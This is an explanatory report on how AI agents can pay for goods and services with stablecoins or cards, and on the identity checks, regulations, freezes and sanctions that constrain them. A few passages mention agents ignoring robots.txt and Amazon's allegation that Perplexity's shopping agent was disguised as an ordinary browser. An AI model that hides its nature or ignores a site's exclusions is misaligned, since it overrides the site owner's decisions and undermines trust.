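To use a crypto-funded card, a customer sends stablecoins to the card company, which holds them. For a $180 purchase, the card network approves and settles the payment in the usual way, and the card company deducts $180 from the customer's balance. The shop doesn't need to know that crypto was involved. McKinsey puts spending on stablecoin-linked cards at $4.5 billion in 2025, up 673% in a year. Batra and colleagues estimate about $15 billion, which they exclude from their count. Both figures rely on data from Artemis, so they probably differ in which cards or months they include. Both are a tiny fraction of Visa's $14 trillion, although these cards work almost anywhere that takes Visa or Mastercard.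 The card company has to know who its customer is, so an agent can use the card only on a customer's behalf.

Gift cards let buyers spend cryptocurrency at some shops that don't accept it directly. Bitrefill, for example, sells gift cards and phone credit for cryptocurrency. The buyer receives a code, which the shop treats like any other gift card. This suits an agent that wants $50 of goods from one large retailer, but the shop will still ask for a delivery address, and it is hard to get a refund for a code that someone has already used.

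A shop that uses a payment processor can offer crypto as an option at checkout. In June 2025 Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, began letting merchants accept USDC on Base, with help from Coinbase and Stripe. Merchants receive local currency unless they ask for USDC. This makes accepting crypto much easier because the shop doesn't have to handle a token. However, the processor decides which purchases go through, and it has its own legal duties and list of forbidden goods.

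BIS finds that stablecoins perform unevenly in cross-border payments after accounting for fees, exchange-rate margins and the cost of getting money in and out of stablecoins. An agent that converts to dollars for every purchase can lose more on the conversion than it saves on the transfer.

### What needs a legal person

Some purchases are closed to a program however much money it has, because the seller wants someone who will be bound by a promise.

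A landlord who lets an office for three years relies on being able to sue if the tenant stops paying rent. If the tenant paid all the rent in advance, that risk would disappear, but it would still be unclear who is liable if the tenant starts a fire. The law does not recognize a program as a tenant, so a lease in its name would bind nobody.

A program can pay a freelancer for one finished job, but only a human or a company can hire that person as an employee. A US employer has to withhold tax, report what it paid and, in most states, carry insurance for workplace injuries. It does this under a tax number, and the application for that number must name a responsible individual.

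Ordinary supplier contracts have a milder form of the same problem. Suppliers often ship first and send an invoice due in 30 days, which amounts to an unsecured loan, and a blockchain address is a poor credit risk. Suppliers also need a legal name for the invoice and someone to hold responsible if the goods cause harm. A program can avoid the credit problem for standard goods by paying in advance. For a custom-made machine with a warranty, both sides need a contract that a court will enforce.

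The usual solution is for a person to register a company, which signs the lease, employs the staff and lets the agent make the payments. The agent may then do nearly all the work, but the person who registered the company can still be found.

### A month of rented computing

Suppose an agent wants to rent a small server for a month for $40 from a conventional host that accepts stablecoins through a processor. The table marks each point where a company could ask who is buying.

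| Step | Who could ask | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner buys 40 USDC with bank money | The exchange | A full identity check |
| The agent keeps the USDC in a wallet | The wallet company, if there is one | An email address or more |
| The agent opens the host's website | The host or its security company | Proof that the visitor is human |
| The agent creates an account | The host | A name, an address, a phone number, sometimes a passport |
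| The agent pays | The payment processor | An email address, or identification for a large sum |
| The host records the sale | The host, for its taxes | The customer's country |
| The server runs | The host | An explanation or identification, after a complaint |
| The month ends and the agent renews | The host and the processor | Any of the above again |

An agent that earns USDC by selling translations doesn't need an exchange to get it, and an agent that holds its own key doesn't need a wallet company. Neither the network nor the USDC contract requires identification to process a payment.

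The other points depend on the host. Hosts that take cards check new customers partly because a stolen card can lead to a chargeback. A confirmed USDC payment removes that risk, but the customer could still use the server to send spam or attack other computers, which damages the host's reputation and can get its IP addresses blocked. Hosts therefore have reason to check customers who pay in crypto at least as carefully as the rest. Hetzner, a large German host, may ask new customers for an identity document for orders of any size.

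A European host that sells to consumers has to charge the VAT of the customer's country, so it needs evidence of where the customer is, such as a billing address or the location of their internet connection. This rule is hard to apply to an agent, which has no home address and whose connection may lead to another rented server.

On a marketplace such as Akash, an agent arranges to rent a server in a few transactions. It publishes what it needs, picks a bid and locks up the money. The server's owner can still refuse to bid, or stop the software if complaints arrive.

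The check after a complaint is the hardest to plan for because it can come at any time, even if the agent passed the first checks. If the host suspends the server and demands a passport, the agent can't supply one, so it loses the rest of the month's rent and any data stored only there. To keep running, the agent would need copies of its data elsewhere and enough money for a second host, which would raise the cost of a $40 server to about $80.

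### Agents that pay by card

Most owners of AI agents already have a payment card, and almost every online shop accepts cards, so several companies have built ways for agents to pay with them. The bank knows the customer, so the difficulty, unlike the one stablecoins address, is giving the bank some sign that the customer wanted the agent to buy this item at this price.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. It relies on "mandates", statements that the customer signs cryptographically. For example, a customer who wants an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $200 when they go on sale signs an intent mandate with those conditions. The agent can then buy the tickets while the customer is away, but only if the purchase fits the mandate. If the customer is present, they instead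 sign a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

If the customer later disputes the charge, the mandates show what the customer agreed to, but they won't settle every case. An intent mandate for "two good seats under $200" leaves room for argument about which seats are good, and a dishonest website can trick a customer into signing a mandate as easily as into making a payment.

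OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month, together with a checkout inside ChatGPT that started with US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. The buyer chooses a product in the chat and confirms the order. Stripe then issues a token that stands in for the buyer's card. The token works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a thief who copied it could not spend it elsewhere. ChatGPT passes the token to the seller, whose own payment company charges the card. The seller can decline the order. If it accepts, it ships the goods and handles returns as it would for any other customer.

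| | AP2 | OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source of money | The customer's card | The customer's card | Stablecoins at an address |
| What limits a purchase | The signed mandate | A token for one seller, with a maximum and an expiry time | A signature for one amount and one recipient |
| Who has identified the payer | The card issuer | The card issuer | Possibly nobody |
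| If the goods never arrive | Chargeback | Chargeback | No refund procedure |
| Payments of one cent | Uneconomic by card | Uneconomic by card | Possible |

Google and Coinbase wrote an extension to AP2 that lets an agent settle in stablecoins through x402, so an owner could use the same kind of mandate for card and stablecoin payments. ChatGPT Wallet, which dates from November 2026, gives agents another way to pay with ordinary cards.

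Cards are usually the better choice for a person who wants help with shopping. More shops accept them, they offer refunds, and the seller's fee on a $40 order is $1.46, which sellers already build into their prices. Stablecoins are better for very small purchases and for sellers who can't get a card account. They are also the only one of these options that a program with no cardholder behind it can use, because every card payment traces back to a customer whom a bank has identified and can bill.

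### Shops that turn agents away

A shop doesn't have to serve an agent that has a valid card. Amazon has asked many outside AI agents to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a file that sets out where automated visitors may go on a website, but agents can ignore the file. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop for a customer, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

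In March 2026, a federal judge sided with Amazon at an early stage of the case because the customer's permission did not replace Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning survives, a shop will be able to exclude any agent it dislikes, however the agent pays. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. It earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore, and its own shopping agent can buy from other companies' websites.

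eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to forbid "buy-for-me" agents and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Shopify added a similar notice to its merchants' robots.txt files in July 2025, which rules out automated purchases without a final review step. Shopify has at the same time worked with OpenAI on purchases in ChatGPT, so its objection is to agents that arrive without an agreement. An agent with a well-known company behind it can get one. A program that runs on its own has nobody to negotiate for it.

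Banks' ordinary security checks can stop an agent's payment, even without any rule about AI. In the European Union and the UK, banks must confirm most online card payments with two separate proofs, such as the customer's phone and a fingerprint. An agent working at night therefore has to wait until its owner is awake to approve the payment in the bank's app. Some payments, including many below €30, can be exempted, but the bank can refuse the exemption. Fraud filters can also block an agent, because filling in forms within seconds from a rented server looks much like testing stolen card numbers.

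## Identity checks at exchanges, on-ramps and off-ramps

On-ramps are services that convert bank money into crypto, and off-ramps do the reverse. A large exchange such as Coinbase is both. Such an exchange has a commercial reason to check its customers as well as a legal one, because it needs bank accounts, and a bank can close them if it suspects the exchange of serving criminals.

### Opening an account

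A new customer gives a name, address and date of birth, and usually photographs a passport and their own face so software can compare the two. The exchange checks the name against sanctions lists, which contain people and organizations that companies may not deal with. It may also ask about the customer's job and expected trading, so it can later spot activity that doesn't fit.

An exchange's customer, like a bank's, has to be a human or a legal entity such as a company. A company can open an account for its program to use. The exchange then asks for the company's registration papers and the names of the people who own or control it, typically anyone with a stake of 25% or more. If there is no such person, international standards require the exchange to identify a senior manager instead, so even a company whose software makes every decision has to name a human.

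Criminals do get past these checks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warns of deepfakes and synthetic identities in its July 2026 review of crypto rules. But an account under a false identity is a poor place to keep a program's money long term, because the exchange can repeat its checks at any time and block the balance.

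### Depositing crypto

Suppose an agent sells translations for USDC, and its owner sends 500 USDC of the earnings to an exchange. The exchange looks up the sending address in a tracing company's database, which labels addresses that belong to shops, other exchanges, thieves or sanctioned groups. The exchange then traces earlier payments through the ledger.

Suppose an agent's address receives 100 USDC from a thief, then 900 from ordinary customers, and then sends 500. Because the money has mixed, how much of the 500 counts as stolen depends on which tracing convention is applied.

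| Rule | Stolen part of the 500 USDC |
|---|---|
| The first money in is the first out | 100 |
| Every payment contains the same share of stolen money | 50 |
| The last money in is the first out | 0 |
| Any contact with stolen money taints the whole balance | 500 |

USDC's contract stores only a total for each address, so the ledger can't show which payment a particular token came from. One exchange can therefore accept a deposit that another, with different rules or limits, rejects. An agent also can't refuse tokens that a stranger sends to its address, so its owner should keep invoices to show where its other tokens came from.

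If a deposit looks suspicious, the exchange can hold it, ask for an explanation or close the account. It may also have to report the deposit to the authorities. In the United States, a crypto exchange must generally report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them. It must not tell the customer about the report, so the agent's owner might see a delay and never learn the reason.

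### Withdrawals and the travel rule

Before a withdrawal, the exchange also screens the destination address. It may have to send information about the customer to whoever receives the money. This duty, the "travel rule", began with bank transfers. FATF (2026) describes its extension to crypto companies, which must obtain, keep and immediately pass on details of the sender and the recipient.

For example, the agent's owner sends $5,000 in USDC from one exchange to a data seller's account at another. The first exchange sends the second the owner's name, account number and address, along with the seller's name and account number. The second exchange checks the seller's name against its records and screens the owner's name. The exchanges share these details over a private messaging network because a USDC transfer has no field for names and the ledger is public. If the second exchange is in a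 country without a travel rule, it may have no system for receiving the message, and the first must decide whether to go ahead with the transfer.

The travel rule applies differently when one end of a transfer is a self-custody wallet, because the holder keeps the private key and no company at that end can exchange the required customer information.

| Transfer | FATF's standard | United States | European Union |
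|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange to exchange | Countries may reduce the checks below $1,000 or €1,000 | Details accompany transfers from $3,000 | Details accompany transfers of any size |
| Exchange to self-custody wallet | Exchange gets the details from its own customer | Exchange keeps records from $3,000 | Exchange collects details at any amount, and above €1,000 assesses whether its customer controls the wallet |
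| Wallet to wallet | No duty | No duty | No duty |

A wallet's owner can pass the European control check by signing a message with the wallet's private key or by making a small test transfer from the wallet, and software can do either. Providing the recipient's name is harder when the recipient is a software agent. An exchange customer paying an agent for a translation can enter the name of the agent's owner, but if the agent has no owner, the customer has no truthful name to enter.

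### Registration and pending changes in the United States

In the US, a business that exchanges or transmits crypto for other people counts as a money transmitter. It must run an anti-money-laundering program, keep records, and register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 180 days of starting. Registering only notifies FinCEN, which does not vet applicants the way a bank regulator would. Most states require a separate license, which is harder to get.

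Someone who uses crypto only to buy things for themselves doesn't have to register as a money transmitter. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, neither does a company that only supplies self-custody wallet software. An agent that pays its own suppliers therefore shouldn't require registration. If the agent collected money from some customers and forwarded it to others, its operator could well be running an unregistered money transmitter.

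In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the $3,000 threshold to $250 for international transfers and writing crypto explicitly into the rule. They withdrew the proposal on 6 November 2026, so the threshold stays at $3,000. NewsBTC's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Crypto Travel Rule Expansion in Separate November Move* (2026) stresses that existing duties remain. Boucher, Fisch and colleagues (2020) noted when the proposal came out that FinCEN's guidance already applied the rule to crypto. Exchanges still have to rely on that guidance because the rule itself does not explicitly mention crypto.

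Congress has not decided who should supervise crypto markets more broadly. The Clarity Act, a market structure bill, failed to advance in a Senate procedural vote on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) describes it as still pending on 22 October. The GENIUS Act of 2025 does give stablecoin issuers their own duties.

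### Three European regulations

The EU has split the subject among three laws that apply directly in every member country.

| Regulation | Main effect on exchanges | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Markets in Crypto-Assets (MiCA) | A license, valid across the EU | 30 December 2024, with a transition for existing companies until 1 July 2026 at the latest |
| Transfer of Funds | Sender and recipient details with every transfer | 30 December 2024 |
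| Anti-Money Laundering | Common identity checks and a ban on anonymous accounts | 10 July 2027 |

Now that MiCA's transition period has ended, a company serving EU customers generally needs a license. MiCA exempts services that run without any intermediary, but regulators have to decide case by case whether a service with administrators or a company behind its website is exempt.

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation is already law but will not apply until July 2027. Exchanges will then have to identify even one-time customers, whatever the amount, and carry out fuller checks from €1,000. They also won't be able to offer accounts for coins designed to hide the sender and the amount. The regulation does not ban self-custody wallets, but exchanges will have to assess the risk of transfers to and from them and respond in proportion, for example by asking for more information about where the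 money came from.

### Money that never meets a ramp

An exchange checks only the money that passes through it, so an agent that earns USDC and spends it with sellers who accept it can avoid exchanges. Those sellers usually have rent to pay, however. Suppose each recipient spends a share *r* of the tokens they receive on other people's goods and services, and sells the rest for bank money. One dollar that enters the circuit then pays for

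1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

dollars of purchases before it leaves. If recipients spend 10% of their tokens, that is $1.11. At 80% it is $5. The share is hard to measure, because a seller who deposits tokens at an exchange may want dollars or may only want the exchange to store them.

McKinsey's estimate of stablecoin payments in 2025 gives a rough ceiling on the size of the circuit, in which people spend the tokens they receive instead of exchanging them for ordinary money. The total is $164 billion after excluding payments between businesses, since most businesses presumably have bank accounts and contracts. That is about 1% of what people spend on Visa cards. It still includes tokens that leave the circuit, such as payments to shops whose processor immediately converts them to dollars and remittances that families abroad exchange for cash. If recipients spent 20% of the money again as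 tokens, about $33 billion would stay in the circuit for at least one more purchase.

Purchases by software are far smaller than McKinsey's $164 billion. Ling and colleagues' upper estimate of independent demand for x402 on Base is $20.3 million in 280 days, or about $26 million a year. McKinsey's figure is around 6,000 times as large. A program that needs mostly data, freelance work and a little computing could still operate inside the circuit.

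Exchanges can also affect an agent that doesn't use them. When a freelance designer deposits USDC that the agent paid them, the exchange sees the agent's address in the previous transfer. If it has linked that address to a theft, it may freeze the designer's money, and the designer will probably stop working for the agent.

FATF found that countries with a partial ban on crypto often forbid its use as a means of payment but allow people to trade it as an investment. In such a country, an exchange customer could legally buy USDC but not use it to pay for a translation.

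### How evenly countries apply the rules

FATF's standards bind nobody directly. Countries write their own laws, and assessors rate how well those laws match the standards.

| Rating on crypto rules | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 40 | 51 |
| Partially compliant | 68 | 64 |
| Non-compliant | 29 | 33 |
| Countries and territories assessed | 138 | 149 |

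Only 35% of the places rated are in the top two groups. The one fully compliant place is the Bahamas, the former home of FTX, an exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after misusing billions of dollars of its customers' money. The ratings concern whether suitable laws and powers exist, so a good rating does not show that exchanges follow the rules. Many ratings are also old. The United States' dates from 2020, and the United Arab Emirates was rated "partially compliant" in 2021, though it now reports a full set of crypto rules.

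FATF's more recent survey gives a more favorable picture. Of 109 governments, 91 (83%) reported that they had passed a travel rule, compared with 85 of 117 (73%) a year earlier. About half of that ten-point rise comes from the smaller number of respondents. The 109 also exclude countries that ban crypto companies outright or did not answer, and the 91 are only 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network. The survey relies on governments' own unverified answers. FATF's assessors found that only 43 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the requirement for preventive measures, which includes the travel rule.

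Enforcement lags further behind. Of the 91 governments with a travel rule, 55 had not yet issued a finding or directive, or taken any other action against a company over it. FATF suggests this is because many of the laws are too new and some supervisors are still working with companies to correct problems. Similarly, 95 jurisdictions require crypto companies to have a license or registration, but only 76 had granted one, the same number as in 2025.

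Trading is concentrated, so the gaps matter less than the counts suggest. FATF's separate table covers its members and other important crypto markets, which together make up about 97% of the global market. Most report having a travel rule, but Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam report none, and Russia and Thailand are still introducing theirs.

Crypto companies can serve customers in countries where they have no office. FATF reports that some of these offshore companies seek customers where they are unlicensed, and that some relax their identity checks to attract business. Only 39 of 114 jurisdictions said they require a license both from local companies and from certain offshore ones. Governments have responded with public warnings, removal from app stores, restrictions on dealing with domestic banks, and prosecution. Customers of weakly supervised companies can lose access to their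 money when a government acts against the company.

Regulation has added few identity checks to DeFi. FATF's standards cover a DeFi service if a person or company controls it, even if that controller is hard to find, but not if nobody controls it. Of 142 governments, 132 had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that the standards cover. Four had introduced a licensing or registration requirement for such services, and two had licensed or registered at least one.

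### Penalties for exchanges

The best-known case is Binance. *Binance money laundering scandal explained* (Hetler and Heaton, 2025) traces the US criminal charges against the exchange to its lax compliance. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. It remained the largest exchange despite the penalty.

Smaller companies have also faced large penalties. In October 2025, Canada's financial intelligence agency fined the payment platform Cryptomus almost 177 million Canadian dollars for failing to report transactions that the company had reason to link to child abuse material, fraud, ransomware and sanctions evasion (Krebs, 2025, *Canada Fines Cybercrime Friendly Cryptomus $176M*). Dozens of other money businesses used the same Vancouver street address as Cryptomus, but none of them were physically there.

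Two months later, a US exchange that connected individual buyers and sellers pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitter, to break anti-money-laundering rules and to violate the Travel Act, a law against using interstate commerce for certain crimes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The case shows that a company can have an exchange's duties even if its customers trade directly with each other.

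In November 2026 the US went further and ordered its financial institutions to stop all transfers to and from MEXC Global, a large exchange. HedgeCo.Net's *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) reports the Treasury's finding that over five years MEXC had handled at least $16 billion connected to cybercrime and to Iranian, North Korean and Russian sanctions evasion. That is about 16 days of MEXC's business at its September rate of over $1 billion a day. The order takes effect 30 days after its official publication, which was due on 10 November, so banks should have to comply from about 10 December. It applies to US institutions, and MEXC can still serve customers elsewhere.

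### Measuring illicit money

Estimates of criminal money in crypto start from addresses that investigators have linked to crimes. They rise later as investigators identify more addresses, and they miss ordinary crimes, such as tax evasion, that leave no distinctive trace on the ledger.

Comsure, a compliance consultancy, quotes FATF's figure of about $51 billion for fraud and scams in 2024. That is equivalent to under 0.2% of the $28 trillion to $62 trillion in stablecoin transfers in 2025, but most of those transfers are not payments. It is equivalent to between 9% and 15% of Batra and colleagues' figure of $350 billion to $550 billion for stablecoin payments. Supporters and critics can therefore describe the same amount as negligible or alarming, depending on which total they compare it with. Both percentages are rough, because the years differ and the fraud figure isn't limited to stablecoins.

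Chainalysis, which counts more kinds of crime, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. Most of the increase over 2024 came from sanctioned organizations. Such totals depend heavily on sanctions policy, because payments to a recipient can start to count as illicit when a government adds it to a sanctions list.

Identity checks failed in two money-laundering cases. US authorities say the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up an investment fraud that had allegedly laundered €460 million from more than 5,000 victims. FATF's account of that case mentions bank transfers, a corporate structure in Hong Kong, and exchange accounts in different names. Both operations relied on companies that should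 have checked who their customers were, so stricter rules for self-custody wallets would have left much of the problem in place.

### Should self-custody wallets face checks?

FATF argues for checks because a payment between two self-custody wallets involves no company that must identify the parties or report suspicions. A thief can pass money through several such wallets before it reaches an exchange, which makes it harder to tell whose it was. Stablecoins add to the concern because they cross borders almost instantly. Of the 66 governments that rated the risk of these payments, 58 called it high. BIS similarly thinks public blockchains may need "fundamentally different rules" against financial crime.

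That rating is based on little data. Only 31 of 133 governments collect data on such payments to assess the risk. FATF tried to measure how large the payments are, but the tracing companies' figures differed too much for it to publish a definite answer. Governments may well be right that the risk is high, but they can't yet compare it with the risk at badly run exchanges.

In December 2020, FinCEN, part of the US Treasury, proposed that banks and exchanges report any customer's transfer above $10,000 to or from a self-custody wallet. The report would have included the other party's name and physical address (Reed Smith, 2020). Smart contracts and ownerless agents have neither, so a customer could not have supplied truthful details for a large payment to one. The Treasury formally withdrew the proposal on 19 August 2024.

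Critics had argued that the proposal was unworkable. Unchained quotes Yaya Fanusie of the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, as seeing "pretty strong consensus" that self-custody wallets could not technically meet the same obligations as custodial ones. This is a strong argument against requiring wallet software to check its users, since the developer holds no money and may not know who has installed it. It is a weaker argument against requiring exchanges to ask their own customers whom they are paying, because European exchanges already do this.

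Privacy is the more serious objection. Michael Mosier, a former acting director of FinCEN, welcomed the withdrawal and compared such checks to putting "everyone's home address in a public phone book", according to CoinDesk (2024). The reports would have gone only to the government, but the comparison is partly fair because a name in one report would link that person to all the address's other payments on the public ledger. Exchanges' identity files have also leaked. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff for the details of about 70,000 customers, including home addresses and images of identity documents. Thieves who know where someone lives and how wealthy they are can threaten them in person.

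The other objection to requiring proof of identity for every wallet is that it would exclude people who have none from stablecoins. Hundreds of millions of people lack official proof of identity, and similar requirements already keep many of them out of banks. If checks apply only at exchanges, they can still be paid in tokens, though they would need someone else's help to get bank money.

Governments disagree about how to regulate self-custody wallets. Ledger Insights' *US Treasury, FinCEN publish AML, BSA rule proposals for GENIUS Act stablecoins* reports that the US proposals for stablecoin issuers add no requirements for these wallets, while several other jurisdictions require extra checks. The EU's check on transfers above €1,000 is a compromise that suits an agent with an identified owner. The owner proves control of the wallet once and can then fund it from an exchange, and the agent's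 later payments to other wallets don't require names.

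## Control after entry: frozen tokens, sanctioned contracts and filtered access

An agent that never uses an exchange can still lose the use of its money. The companies that issue USDC and USDT can freeze their tokens at any address, including one in self-custody, and other companies can refuse to relay the agent's transactions.

### How an issuer freezes a token

The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer whose sender or recipient is on it. Circle freezes an address by sending a transaction that adds it to the list, which costs a few cents in gas. The holder's private key still produces valid signatures, but the contract no longer acts on them, so transfers from the address fail, including x402 payments.

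Tether's contract works slightly differently:

| | USDC | USDT on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen address tries to send | Rejected | Rejected |
| Someone sends to a frozen address | Rejected | Accepted, and the tokens get stuck |
| Issuer destroys the frozen tokens | No built-in function, but Circle can replace the code | Built-in function |
| Issuer halts all transfers at once | Possible | Possible |

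Tether can destroy stolen tokens and issue the same amount to the victim or the police. For users of self-custody wallets, this is the closest equivalent to a bank reversing a payment.

A freeze applies to one token at one address on one blockchain. Suppose an agent has 300 USDC and 0.1 ether at an address on Ethereum, and Circle freezes the USDC. The agent can still spend the ether. It can also earn USDC at a new address, but the 300 USDC stays where it is until Circle unfreezes the old address.

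From 2023 to 2025, Tether froze about $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses and Circle froze about $109 million at 372, according to AMLBot, a company that screens crypto addresses. Tether's reserves are only a little over twice Circle's, so size doesn't explain the thirtyfold difference in the amounts frozen. Tether often acts on a request from police, while Circle generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. In February 2026, Tether reported freezing $4.2 billion in total since it began. These figures predate the Binance theft of October 2026 and the large freezes that followed it.

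### Late freezes and disputed ones

A freeze transaction takes only seconds to reach the ledger once an issuer decides to freeze an address. Tether takes longer because several of its key holders must approve each freeze. The first submits a public proposal, so anyone watching the ledger can see which address is about to be frozen. AMLBot described a case on Tron in which 44 minutes passed between the proposal and the freeze. It estimated that owners of targeted addresses had moved about $78 million out during such gaps since 2017.

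The decision to freeze can take much longer. Thieves who robbed the trading service Drift in April 2026 spent hours moving more than $200 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum through CCTP, Circle's own transfer protocol. Each transfer needed a signature from Circle's servers. Critics asked why Circle hadn't stopped them, and Circle answered that it freezes money when the law requires it to, not on its own judgment. Freezing on suspicion would stop more thieves, but it would also freeze more innocent customers' money.

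Issuers can also freeze funds whose owners have good grounds to object. In May 2025 a New York court ordered Circle to freeze about $57.7 million in USDC during a lawsuit over Libra, a token that Argentina's president had promoted. The judge lifted the freeze nearly three months later. Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether over a freeze of about $44.7 million and alleged that Tether had followed an informal request from Bulgarian police. Both disputes reached a court because someone with a legal identity could appear there, which a software agent without an owner couldn't do.

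### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to have the technology to "block, freeze, and reject" illegal transactions and to carry out lawful orders, such as a warrant to seize tokens.

In April 2026, FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed detailed rules in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the proposal separates an issuer's direct dealings with a holder, such as issuing and redeeming tokens, from everything that happens to the tokens afterward. A USDC payment from one agent to another falls in the second category because Circle takes part only through its smart contract.

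| Issuer's duty | Direct customers | Later holders |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who they are and what they do | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes, above $5,000 | No |
| Block, freeze and reject illegal transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out lawful orders | Yes | Yes |
| Enforce US sanctions | Yes | Yes |

An agent that earns USDC from customers is a later holder, so Circle would not have to identify it but would have to be able to freeze its money.

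According to the proposal, most illicit stablecoin activity takes place among later holders, but FinCEN decided against requiring reports on them because the burden could outweigh the benefit. In a separate June proposal, FinCEN and the banking agencies also limited identity checks to direct customers, calling checks on every holder unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*).

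Sanctions are harder to reconcile with this approach. The proposal treats an issuer as controlling its tokens wherever they circulate, because the issuer's contract can freeze them. If Circle let a sanctioned person use the USDC contract, it would be providing a prohibited service, and the government could fine it even if it didn't know the person was sanctioned. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that an issuer may have no way to recognize a sanctioned person whose address isn't on OFAC's list. The issuer therefore has good reason to freeze doubtful addresses and deal with complaints afterward.

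Regulators have not finished the rules on freezing tokens. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, completed its rules on reserves, redemption and custody in October. The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

| Rules | Status | In force |
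|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act | Law | 18 January 2027 |
| OCC rules on reserves, redemption and custody | Final, October 2026 | 18 January 2027 |
| FinCEN and OFAC rules on freezing and sanctions | Proposed, April 2026 | 12 months after the final version |
| Identity checks on direct customers | Proposed, June 2026 | No date yet |

Even if FinCEN and OFAC issued a final version in December 2026, it would not bind anyone until December 2027. But the Act requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens from January 2027, and ordinary sanctions law already covers Circle as a US company. Circle and Tether have been able to freeze tokens for years, so the new rules matter more for how often issuers freeze tokens than for whether they can.

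According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), if an issuer has set up a proper anti-money-laundering program, FinCEN would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. An issuer that knowingly ran an inadequate sanctions program could be fined up to $100,000 a day.

The April proposal covers only issuers formed in the United States, and Tether has its headquarters in El Salvador. The Act separately requires foreign issuers to be able to obey lawful orders. In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, reports that the August proposal raises new questions for foreign stablecoins.

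### Tornado Cash: sanctions against code

A stablecoin is issued by a company that can comply with a government order. The Tornado Cash case tested what a government can do about a smart contract that nobody controls.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment. Roman Storm and other developers put it on Ethereum in 2019. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court opinion, explains how it works. A user deposits 100 ether in a pool that accepts only that amount and receives a secret code. Later the user presents the code and withdraws 100 ether to a new address. If five people have deposited 100 ether each, an observer can't tell which of them made the withdrawal, and tracing becomes much harder with thousands of users.

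The new address needs ether to pay the gas for a withdrawal, but sending it ether from an old address would reveal the link between the two. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the gas and deducting a fee from the withdrawal.

At first the developers could change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, at least 20 of the contracts, including the pools, have been impossible to alter or remove.

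OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. Three months later, it replaced that listing with a broader one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. According to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the government said at the time that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the service, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean state group. Americans could no longer legally use the pools. Circle froze about 75,000 USDC at the listed addresses, and the code-hosting site GitHub temporarily took down the project's pages.

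Tornado Cash's pools kept working after the sanctions, and Willett notes that the sanctions didn't prevent the North Korean thieves from withdrawing their ether. But they created trouble for bystanders. Pranksters sent small amounts from Tornado Cash to celebrities' public addresses, and some DeFi websites then locked out people who had received such payments.

### The appeals ruling of 2024

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the service to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. They lost in the district court, but on 26 November 2024 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in their favor.

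The case depended on whether the Tornado Cash pools are "property", because the sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasons that people can own property and that owners can normally keep others from using it. He concludes that the pools aren't property because nobody can keep anyone from using them.

The Treasury answered that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett concludes that the pools are neither. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who uses an unchangeable smart contract has no operator on the other side. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett considers the pools a tool that people use to perform a service, rather than a service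 in themselves.

The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. The court replied that the fees came from a separate relayer registry contract, which the project's token holders could still change.

The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction. It called the government's concerns legitimate and left it to Congress to update a law from 1977.

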